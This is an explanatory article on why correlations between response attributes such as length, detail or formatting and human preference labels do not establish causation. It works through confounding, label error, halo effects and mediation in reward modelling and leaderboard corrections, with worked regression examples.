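# Correlation and causation in explaining preferences by response attributes

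## Preference labels, response attributes and the question of cause

Companies that build AI assistants collect human judgments about which of two responses to the same request is better. They use these judgments to train language models, the systems that write the responses, and to rank models on public leaderboards. Researchers also study the judgments to find which attributes of a response people prefer. An attribute is any describable property, such as length, level of detail, tone or use of lists.

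Response attributes rarely vary one at a time. Long answers usually contain more facts, headings and bold text than short ones. A large collection of choices can therefore show that long answers are chosen more often without showing whether length affected the choices.

### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of a user's prompt, two responses to it, and a preference label recording which response a judge chose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) describes three steps in making a preference dataset: someone writes a prompt, one or more language models generate candidate responses, and a judge, usually a person, picks one.

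The middle step limits what researchers can learn from the labels. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, no number of labels will show which values the judges prefer. Movva and colleagues found that responses differ in different ways in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instructions. PRISM's responses come from 21 different models, and those within a pair differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ mostly in content.

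Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the judges differ too. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, ordinary users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

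Developers often use such labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they usually build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model to convert its internal representation of the text into a score. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly. In the method that was standard when ChatGPT appeared, developers trained the reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

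The labels are choices, though, and the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of a judge choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all pairs. A pair adds only 0.13 to this sum if the chosen response leads by two points but 2.13 if it trails by two, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order influence training most. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure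 as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not imply that human values lie on a single scale.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also does not include the judge's reasons. Two scoring rules that give the same score differences on the training pairs fit the labels equally well, even if one depends on the number of facts in a response and the other on the number of words.

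### Attaching attributes to responses

Before analysts can study attributes, they have to decide which responses have them. The easiest way is to count features of the text. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government in which users compare two anonymous models. It searches each response for the patterns that mark headers, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji. It measures length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and variety of vocabulary as the share of distinct words within a sliding window of 50 tokens.

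Counting still requires decisions about definitions. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that adjusts for attributes of this kind, treats a response as long only if it has at least one and a half times as many words as the other response. If the longer response in every pair were marked as long, 99.5 per cent of the comparisons in the paper's dataset, MultiPref, would count as differing in length, leaving almost no pairs of equal length to compare them against.

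A search pattern can't measure correctness, so some projects ask people to rate it. For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had raters score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Some of the 0.94 correlation may come from the rating method. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, the same rater gives all five scores, and psychologists have long known that an overall impression can influence a person's ratings of particular qualities.

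Language models now do much of the labelling of response attributes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model given only these labels predicted the human choice in 71.3 per cent of new pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, was right in about 72 per cent. The close match shows that the attributes predict choices well, but it does not show that they caused those choices.

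Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder instead of using the fixed list. This small network breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring components, and a language model then describes each component in words.

An annotation can also miss what readers perceive. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset, whose participants first stated how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated responses. Participants who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a measure of it computed from the text. A finding about detail measured by a program may therefore not apply to the detail readers perceive.

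### One choice, three questions

Suppose a user asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting. One 150-word response says to trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, keep the glass out of the refrigerator because cold blackens the leaves, and change the water every other day. The other says only, "Store it properly and use it soon." An annotator chooses the long, detailed answer over the short, vague one. Suppose most pairs in the dataset are roughly like this.

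Length and detail are both correlated with winning a preference comparison. Such correlations can be calculated from preference labels and attribute annotations alone, and they hold in the dataset whatever the annotators had in mind. Many papers report them. *BA-DPO* reports that in MultiPref, the markedly longer response wins about 2.7 times for every loss. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winners in comparisons of clinical advice were systematically longer, even though preference went against the ratings on safety-critical criteria.

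A causal explanation of a preference identifies the attributes that would change the choice if they alone changed. To test the effect of length, one could pad the vague answer with 140 words of pleasant filler and see whether it now wins, or cut the basil advice to 30 words and see whether it still wins. The dataset contains neither version. An annotator who cares about usable instructions and one who is impressed by length would give the same label, and we could not distinguish them even with a million more pairs of the same kind.

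A reward model trained on these labels may not learn to reward the attributes that influenced the annotators. Suppose that every annotator cared about detail and none cared about length, but the more detailed response was nearly always the longer one. A score that rises with word count would still put nearly all the training pairs in the right order, and the reward model could learn that score or some mixture of length and detail. Movva and colleagues note in a footnote that they cannot be sure their features causally affect human preference, but that models can learn the features anyway. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds the same caveat about language models that act as judges.

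Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses carry separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a judge who weights truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two scores from 0 to 0.9 across training sets while keeping the judge's rule the same. They then tested the resulting reward models on unseen pairs of responses, some with the training correlation intact and some with it reversed.

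| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who checked only pairs resembling the training data would have noticed almost nothing. The condition is also realistic, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

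Agreement with the user may be a natural case of the same thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the winning responses in three datasets were slightly more agreeable than the losing ones, often where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. They infer that such data may lead a model to associate agreement in general with reward, even when the data rewards agreement for a good reason. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the labels and did not measure it in a trained reward model.

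Conversely, an attribute that would influence every annotator has no effect on the labels if the two responses in a pair never differ in it.

### Confounding and potential outcomes

Confounding occurs when a difference in choices or scores appears to come from the attribute under study, the target attribute, but comes from something that varies with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst tests whether a reward model rewards positive sentiment by comparing its average scores for positive and negative responses. Unknown to the analyst, the negative responses contain more typing errors. Suppose the model ignores sentiment but deducts one point for typing errors, which occur in 60 per cent of the negative responses and 10 per cent of the positive ones. The positive responses will then score half a point higher on average, and the analyst will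 wrongly attribute the difference to sentiment. Collecting more responses from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

An attribute can also vary with a trait of the person judging. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts and laypeople who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. The experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also happen to like such answers. Data from this population would overstate how much non-experts like jargon.

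Statisticians express the causal question in terms of potential outcomes. Take a prompt x and a response, and imagine two versions of the response that are identical except that Y(1) has the target attribute and Y(0) lacks it. If R is the score, the effect of the attribute on that response is

R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))

An attribute's effect on a single response is the gap between the response's score and the score its altered version would have. Averaging this gap over many responses gives a treatment effect, of which there are several kinds. Normally only one of the two versions exists, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. If the target attribute is detail, the long basil answer gives Y(1), but Y(0) would have to come from an answer of the same length and tone without the instructions, which nobody wrote.

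The problem is less severe for a reward model than for human annotators. A reward model can score any text at any time, so only the altered response is missing, and researchers can try to produce it by having a language model rewrite the original. With human annotators, the judgment of the altered response is missing too, and researchers can get it only by asking people again.

### What developers do with the answers

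Some developers use findings about attributes to repair their data. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of an unsafe answer. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety section of a standard test, where guessing would score 25 per cent, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, with no detectable loss elsewhere. They did not need to know why people had voted this way, because the repair required only that the labels contained a pattern the developers did not want and that a reward model trained on them learned it.

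Correcting a leaderboard requires stronger evidence. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, began to adjust its rankings for length, headers, bold text and lists by adding these attributes to the Bradley–Terry regression. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the adjustment to emoji and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

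Compar:IA corrects for length and formatting by default. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched the correction on in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The correction removes a bias if formatting sways voters whatever the content, but if better models organise their answers better, it removes part of what made those answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared rankings with and without a correction for formatting against seven tests of capability. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. They conclude that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies the presentation of an answer while holding its content fixed.

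## What a regression of preferences on attributes estimates

The leaderboard corrections for length and formatting come from a regression, and so do most claims that people prefer one attribute after "controlling for" another. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several attributes at once. Analysts hope that including both length and detail will show how much each one matters.

### The model and its coefficients

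For each pair, the analyst subtracts response B's attributes from response A's. If Δ₁ is the difference in length, Δ₂ the difference in detail, and so on up to the last attribute K, the usual model is a logistic regression:

P(A over B) = σ(β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β_KΔ_K)

This regression is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of attributes in place of each response's score. Fitting the model means finding the weights β, called coefficients, that make the recorded choices most probable.

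Suppose the coefficient for the number of facts is 0.5. Take two pairs that match on every other attribute in the model, but A's lead over B is one fact larger in the second pair. The odds that A wins are e^0.5, or 1.65, times as high in the second pair. If A has a 50 per cent chance of winning in the first pair, it has a 62 per cent chance in the second. The coefficient compares pairs already in the dataset and does not come from an experiment in which someone added a fact to a response.

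*MedArena* (2026), which compares language models by having clinicians choose between their answers, adds a skill rating for each model to the weighted sum. Its attributes are length, headers, lists, bold text and the presence of citations. It divides the difference in length by the two responses' combined length, so that 300 characters against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. The skill ratings account for whatever is constant about a model, such as its general accuracy, but not for differences in accuracy among its answers.

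*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports a difference in win rates instead of a coefficient. For each feature, it calculates how much more often a response wins when the feature favours it than when the feature favours its rival, after adjusting for the difference in word count. This difference is easier to interpret than log-odds, but the paper adjusts only for length.

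A coefficient equals the causal effect of its attribute only under demanding conditions. The regression must include every other attribute that affects the choice and varies with the target attribute. The labels must measure these attributes accurately and must not depend on the choice itself. The dataset needs overlap, meaning that otherwise alike responses occur both with and without the target attribute. The regression must also have the correct functional form. For example, if it gives the tenth fact as much weight as the first, the judge must do the same.

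### A judge who ignores length

A small example shows what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose a judge's score S for a response equals its detail D, and length L has no effect on the score. Both attributes have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.7.

The example uses scores and ordinary linear regression because the algebra is shorter. Logistic regression would lead to the same conclusion with more complicated numbers, because its coefficients shrink when the analyst leaves out an attribute that is unrelated to the others.

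Suppose the analyst has word counts but no measure of detail. The coefficient from a regression of score on length alone is

b_L = Cov(L, S) / Var(L) = Cov(L, D) / 1 = 0.70

This is correct as a description, because responses that are one unit longer score 0.70 points higher on average. But padding a response by one unit of length without adding detail would not change its score. The difference between 0.70 and the true effect, which is zero, is omitted-variable bias.

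More generally, if the judge's score is β_L·L + β_D·D, the regression on length alone gives

b_L = β_L + β_D · Cov(L, D) / Var(L)

The bias therefore grows with the effect of the omitted attribute and with its correlation with length. It can also hide an effect. If a judge gave detail a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.7, the estimated coefficient on length would be 0, and the analyst would conclude that length did not matter to this judge.

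Now give the analyst a perfect measure of detail. Linear regression chooses coefficients so that the errors it leaves have no correlation with any attribute in the model, which yields one equation for each attribute:

Cov(L, S) = b_L · Var(L) + b_D · Cov(L, D), or 0.7 = b_L + 0.7 b_D

Cov(D, S) = b_L · Cov(L, D) + b_D · Var(D), or 1 = 0.7 b_L + b_D

The only solution is b_L = 0 and b_D = 1, which is how the judge scores, so controlling for detail works in this case.

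### When the control is badly measured

Nobody can measure a response's detail exactly, the way a program can count its words. An annotator might miss a fact or count a vague sentence as informative. Let the label be M = D + e, where D is the true amount of detail and e is a random error unrelated to the response's length or score.

The label's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in detail. If the reliability is 0.6, the label's variance is 1/0.6, or 1.667, because the random error adds 0.667 to the original 1. The error does not change the covariances, so the equations become

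0.7 = b_L + 0.7 b_M

1 = 0.7 b_L + 1.667 b_M

According to the first equation, b_L = 0.7 − 0.7 b_M. Substituting this into the second gives

1 = 0.49 + (1.667 − 0.49) b_M

b_M = 0.51 / 1.177 = 0.43

b_L = 0.7 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.40

Length still has a coefficient of 0.40 after the analyst controls for detail, and the estimated effect of detail is less than half its true size. The detail label misses some of the detail in responses, and length is correlated with what it misses. Among responses with the same label, the longer ones are therefore more detailed on average, so the coefficient on length includes part of the effect of detail.

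For a correlation ρ and a reliability λ, length's coefficient is

b_L = ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Raising the reliability to 0.8 only lowers the coefficient to 0.23. As the reliability falls towards zero, the coefficient rises back towards 0.70, the value the analyst would get by leaving detail out of the regression.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream to illustrate the general problem. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which were otherwise unconnected. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92 per cent of 10,000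 repetitions of the simulation, ice-cream sales seemed to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat.

Large samples make such mistakes more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would declare an effect statistically significant when the control variable fully explained it. The rate should be 5 per cent. Preference datasets often have 30,000 observations or more, and with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 76 per cent. With a reliability of 0.8, it was still 25 per cent.

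In their calculations, false findings were most common when reliability was between about 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measures make every association hard to detect. Length is measured almost perfectly, so false findings about it don't become rarer when the label for detail is very noisy. The less reliable that label is, the more of detail's effect the regression attributes to length.

A related mistake is to count one attribute twice. Suppose an analyst labels responses for "specificity" and "informativeness", but both labels measure detail, each with a reliability of 0.8. If detail correlates at 0.5 with the score, Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations imply that with 300 observations the analyst has a more than 65 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that both matter independently.

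Label error also makes it hard to rank attributes by importance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) regressed ratings of overall quality on annotators' reports of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight and factual errors a much smaller one, and they concluded that overall ratings under-represent factuality. However, annotators agreed much better about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). If raters care about two attributes equally, the one labelled less reliably gets a smaller weight. Their conclusion may well be right, but part of the difference in weights could come from label error.

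Attributes measured by a program can have the same problem, because a program can count something exactly and still not measure the intended attribute. Chen and colleagues approximated how factual and informative a response was by counting its numbers and capitalised words. Once they took other features into account, this count had almost no association (0.01) with how factual and informative participants found the responses, while length had an association of 0.09. An analyst who used the count to control for factuality would have controlled for very little of what readers perceived.

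### Correcting for label error

Analysts who know a label's reliability can correct for it. In the example, they would subtract the error variance of 0.667 from the label's variance of 1.667 and solve the original equations, which again give 0 for length and 1 for detail. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build this correction into the regression. With several measures of the same attribute, the model can estimate their reliability from how strongly they correlate. With only one, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes.

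The estimate depends a good deal on the assumed reliability. An analyst who assumed a reliability of 0.8 for the detail label, when it was really 0.6, would subtract only half of the error variance and still report a coefficient of 0.28 for length.

The correction also requires more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 required about 80 observations when the control variable was measured perfectly, 180 when its reliability was 0.8 and 1,200 when it was 0.4. A sample of 1,200 is large for a psychology study but not for most preference datasets, so the need for more data is a poor reason to ignore label error.

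The correction, at least in this simple form, can't handle error that isn't random. Suppose annotators partly mistake length for detail, so that their label is M = D + 0.5L with no other error. The judge's score is D, which equals M − 0.5L, so the regression gives length a coefficient of −0.50. The analyst would report that the judge penalises long answers, although the judge ignores length. Random error in the label had the opposite effect, making length look attractive to the judge.

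### The halo effect

The preference itself can also cause errors in attribute labels. A rater who likes a response may rate it as more detailed, accurate and friendly than it is. This is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes, in Nisbett and Wilson's words, as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

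Thorndike (1920) identified the effect in military officers' ratings of other men. For three of the raters, the average correlation between physique and intelligence was 0.31, and between physique and leadership it was 0.39. He thought such correlations were "too high and too even" to reflect the men's actual qualities.

To see what a halo does to a regression, let the judge's score be detail plus a personal reaction u that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to any attribute. This addition leaves all the earlier coefficients unchanged. Now add friendliness F, also with a variance of 1, which is unrelated to detail and has no effect on the score. The judge, though, rates friendliness as F + S, so a response that the judge likes gets a higher friendliness rating. A regression of the score on perfectly measured detail and this friendliness rating gives

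b_detail = 0.5 and b_friendliness = 0.5

The coefficient for detail has now fallen by half, and friendliness appears to matter as much as detail. The friendliness rating contains the judge's personal reaction, so it helps to predict the score, but only because the score influenced the rating. The coefficient for detail was right until the analyst added friendliness as a control, which made it wrong even though the analyst had measured detail perfectly.

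Asking someone else to rate the attributes helps. If the second rater's personal reaction is independent of the first's, the coefficient on friendliness returns to 0 and the coefficient on detail to 1. But people's reactions are not always independent, and Hosking and colleagues still found signs of a halo when separate groups rated overall quality and reported errors. They mixed in responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the prompt, and the instructions told annotators to judge factuality in absolute terms. Yet annotators reported more factual errors in these responses, apparently because they were bad answers to the prompt.

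Confident wording also affected how many errors crowdworkers reported. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. An analyst who used the crowdworkers' labels to control for accuracy would therefore be controlling partly for tone.

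Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality across the responses. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine, since people may rate assertive responses more highly or may perceive good responses as more assertive. Asking for assertive responses did raise quality ratings slightly, so a halo effect probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

In the PRISM dataset, which Chen and colleagues used, participants reported their perceptions at the end of each conversation, and only for the response they had rated highest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between these perceptions and the reasons people gave for their choices could partly reflect reconstruction after the choice.

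Using a language model to label the attributes does not avoid the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that language models' assessments of business models shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when an irrelevant sentence named a famous investor or entrepreneur as a backer.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested a simple remedy for halo on six language models that graded student essays on five skills. When each model scored every skill in a separate request instead of all five together, the typical correlation left between scores after accounting for the essays' overall quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so a high raw correlation between two scores is not evidence of a halo. Whether language models showed more halo than trained human graders depended on the method of comparison, and Sunkavalli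 leaves that question open.

### Missing combinations and curved effects

Overlap fails when the dataset lacks the combinations needed to separate two attributes, as it would if every pair were like the two answers about basil. A regression may still return an estimate, because it extends a straight line from the responses in the dataset to the missing combinations. Overlap is particularly hard to achieve with text, as the next section explains.

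An attribute that hardly varies causes a milder form of the same problem. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, the four rarest of the ten kinds of error had zero weight. Each occurred in less than 1 per cent of the outputs. They included harmful content and poor fluency, which the researchers expect would affect people's ratings if they occurred more often.

A regression can also show an effect that doesn't exist because its formula has the wrong shape. Suppose responses contain no facts, one fact or two, in equal numbers, and the judge awards a point for the first fact and nothing for the second. Responses without facts average 100 words and the others average 200, each with a standard deviation of 25. Length has no effect on the score, and the analyst measures everything perfectly. But a regression that is linear in the number of facts has to give the second fact the same weight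 as the first. Length tracks the judge's scores more closely than the number of facts does, so it gets a coefficient of 0.47 points per 100 words. If the analyst enters "none", "one" and "two" as separate categories, length's coefficient goes to zero.

Effects can also differ from one prompt to another. Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with ratings when the user's prompt was longer and when the conversation was about a controversial topic. A single coefficient averages over such differences, so it may not accurately describe either a person who wants a quick fact or one who wants a controversy explained.

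### Collinearity is not bias

When two attributes are very highly correlated, which is called collinearity, the regression has few cases for separating their effects, so its estimates are imprecise. People often confuse collinearity with the biases above because both involve correlated attributes.

Raise the correlation between length and detail to 0.99, measure both perfectly, and keep the judge's personal reaction. In a sample of 400 responses, the standard error of length's coefficient is

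1 / √(400 × (1 − 0.99²)) = 0.35

One sample might give coefficients of 0.5 for length and 0.5 for detail, and the next might give −0.4 and 1.4. The signs can change between samples, but the sum of the two coefficients stays close to 1, with a standard error of 0.05. The analyst can therefore estimate precisely what happens when length and detail rise together, but not when only one rises. If the correlation were exactly 1, any two coefficients that added up to 1 would fit equally well in every sample.

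Short of that, the estimates are right on average, and they get closer to the true value as the data grows. With omitted attributes or noisy labels, more data brings them closer to a wrong value instead. The table shows the 95 per cent interval for length's coefficient from a typical sample. Length's true effect is zero in every row.

| Situation | 400 responses | 40,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
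| Detail measured perfectly, correlation 0.7 | −0.14 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Detail measured perfectly, correlation 0.99 | −0.69 to 0.69 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Detail measured with reliability 0.6, correlation 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| Detail left out, correlation 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.71 |

An analyst can at least tell from a wide interval that the data cannot separate the attributes. The interval of 0.38 to 0.41 looks like an excellent estimate, and the analyst would have no way to tell from the regression's output that it is wrong.

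The two problems often occur together. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.99 and the detail label has a reliability of 0.6, length's coefficient is 0.96 in a large enough sample. Nearly all of detail's effect then appears in length's coefficient because length is measured more reliably.

### Why good prediction is not enough

Analysts often test a regression on choices they did not use to fit it. This is a sensible way to detect overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data, but a model with biased coefficients can easily pass the test.

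In the same example, with the correlation at 0.7, the detail label's reliability at 0.6 and no personal reaction, the noisy label alone explains 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Adding length raises this to 71 per cent, and the improvement will hold on new responses from the same source, so a model meant to predict scores should include length. Padding responses will not raise their scores, even though the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.40 points per unit.

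Quite different sets of attributes can also predict preferences about equally well. Chen and colleagues first modelled ratings using only which language model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. This explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings among responses to the same prompt. Adding seven features meant to capture attributes such as factuality and helpfulness raised the figure to 22.6 per cent. Adding five others instead, including length, formatting and refusals, raised it to 23.1 per cent. An analyst who had tried only one of these sets could have given a plausible account of what people value, with almost the same fit whichever set they used.

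The essay *Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work* argues that, in general, competing causal explanations can produce identical data. The analyst assumes which variables affect which others and then uses the data to estimate how strongly. Someone has to change one of the variables to find out whether the assumption was right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a partial test of this kind, in which accuracy held up until they reversed the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following.

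Sometimes a regression passes such a test. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted logistic regressions to language models' choices between pairs of numbers and between pairs of names. It then built new pairs that differed in one feature, keeping the other identified features as similar as possible, and compared the win rates with the regressions' predictions. Predicted and observed win rates had a correlation of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points, respectively. For example, being a multiple of ten raised a number's win rate 31 to 35 percentage points above an even chance.

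The new pairs held constant only the features that the researchers had identified, so an attribute missing from the regression could have affected both results in the same way. This is still evidence that regression can recover causal effects under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because a program can calculate exactly whether a number is a multiple of ten or what its digits add up to, and it is easy to find another number that differs in one of these respects and hardly at all in the others. It is much harder to find two paragraphs that differ only in their level of detail.

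## What it means to change one attribute of a text

An editor could make the short answer about basil, "Store it properly and use it soon", 100 words longer by repeating the advice and praising the smell of fresh basil, or by adding instructions for trimming the stems and changing the water. A developer could instead ask a language model for about 100 more words and let it decide what to write. A judge may well like one of these changes and dislike another, yet "the effect of length" could refer to the effect of any of them.

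### Three ways to lengthen an answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried a version of each. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of language models, under different restrictions. GPT-4 also judged each answer against the one it had written without restrictions, so a win rate of 50 per cent means the restriction made no difference.

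Repeating each answer three times lengthened it without adding content, and the win rate fell below 50 per cent. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than unrestricted ones.

Asking for an answer that covered everything relevant had the opposite effect. These answers won 66 per cent of comparisons, while answers restricted to the most crucial points won 16 per cent. Human judges gave similar results, at 62 and 11 per cent. GPT-4 wrote a new answer each time and could have changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of added content.

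Finally, Hu and colleagues asked for a number of words and left the content to GPT-4. Its unrestricted answers averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words written | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

So for the same judge, extra length lowered the win rate, raised it, or raised it up to about 700 words and then lowered it slightly.

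The three results are useful to different people. A developer who worries that an assistant could earn higher rewards by writing filler needs to know the effect of padding. Someone writing annotation guidelines may want to know whether annotators value additional information. A developer deciding whether to tell an assistant to write longer answers needs to know what happens when the assistant chooses the extra words.

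### The total effect and the effect with content fixed

A language model asked for a longer answer usually fills some of the added length with more facts. The total effect of length on the score includes the effect of those facts, while the effect with content held fixed includes only that of the additional words.

Suppose that a request for 100 more words leads a model to add three facts. The judge awards 0.2 points for each fact and deducts 0.1 points for every 100 words. The two effects are then

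Total effect = 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.5

Effect with content fixed = −0.1

With everything measured perfectly, a regression of scores on both length and the number of facts gives length a coefficient of −0.1. This is the correct estimate of the effect of padding. But a developer who used it to predict how requesting longer answers would change the score would expect a small loss and get a gain of half a point. The number of facts is a mediator, meaning that it carries part of the request's effect on the score, and controlling for it removes that part.

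In the earlier example of a judge who cared only about detail, leaving detail out of the regression gave length a coefficient of 0.70. That was wrong as an estimate of the effect of padding, but it would be correct as an estimate of the total effect if the responses differed in length only because the writers had received different requests, and if each extra unit of length came with 0.7 units of detail. In most preference datasets, length also varies for other reasons, since some questions need longer answers and some models both write more and know more. With such data, leaving detail out of the regression is not enough to estimate the total effect of requesting a longer response.

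### An early attempt to separate length from information

Hu and colleagues proposed that the quality a judge sees in a response is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measured it with conditional entropy, a statistic that rises when a text includes more new information but not when the same text is repeated. They concluded that length affects win rates mainly by increasing information mass.

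The experiments with repeated and detailed answers fit this conclusion, but the theory is hard to test. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the response, which is close to what they are trying to explain. When the requested length rose from 600–800 words to 800–1,000, information mass increased but the win rate fell. They suggest that the longest answers were less desirable, perhaps because they were less consistent. Without a separate measure of desirability, they could give the same explanation whenever a more informative answer loses.

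They also built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Human judges preferred the concise answers 30 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent against the usual references. The rate for detailed answers fell from 62 to 56 per cent. In another test, training on preference labels made a 70-billion-parameter model's answers 45 per cent longer. The training raised the model's win rate by 8.3 percentage points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against references of similar length, so most of the gain did not depend on writing longer answers than the reference. Matching lengths stops length from deciding the comparison, but it can't show how length affects preferences when content is fixed, because length no longer varies.

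Hu and colleagues criticise an older correction, the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the contribution of length. It gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35 per cent. Human judges preferred these answers 11 per cent of the time when comparing them with longer ones, and 30 per cent of the time when the lengths matched. The 30 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, because the correction is supposed to remove the effect of differences in length. On average, across GPT-4's concise, detailed and quality-enhanced answers, the correction was 16 points away from the ordinary human win rates but only 6 points away from the matched ones. For concise answers from two other models, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, it was about 20 points too high on either comparison.

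Ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also gave detailed answers higher average scores than concise ones. Reber and colleagues later used a language model to rewrite individual responses at different lengths. They concluded that reward models' apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing the average scores of long and short responses.

### How clear is the intervention?

Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about the effects of body weight. In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) discusses consistency, the condition that a person who happened to receive a treatment has the same outcome as they would have had if someone had assigned it to them. Consistency can fail when a treatment has several versions with different effects. For example, a person can lose weight by exercising or by smoking, which affect health differently. On his university web page, Hernán gives "what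 is the effect of obesity on mortality?" as an example of a question that people often take for granted but isn't a good scientific question.

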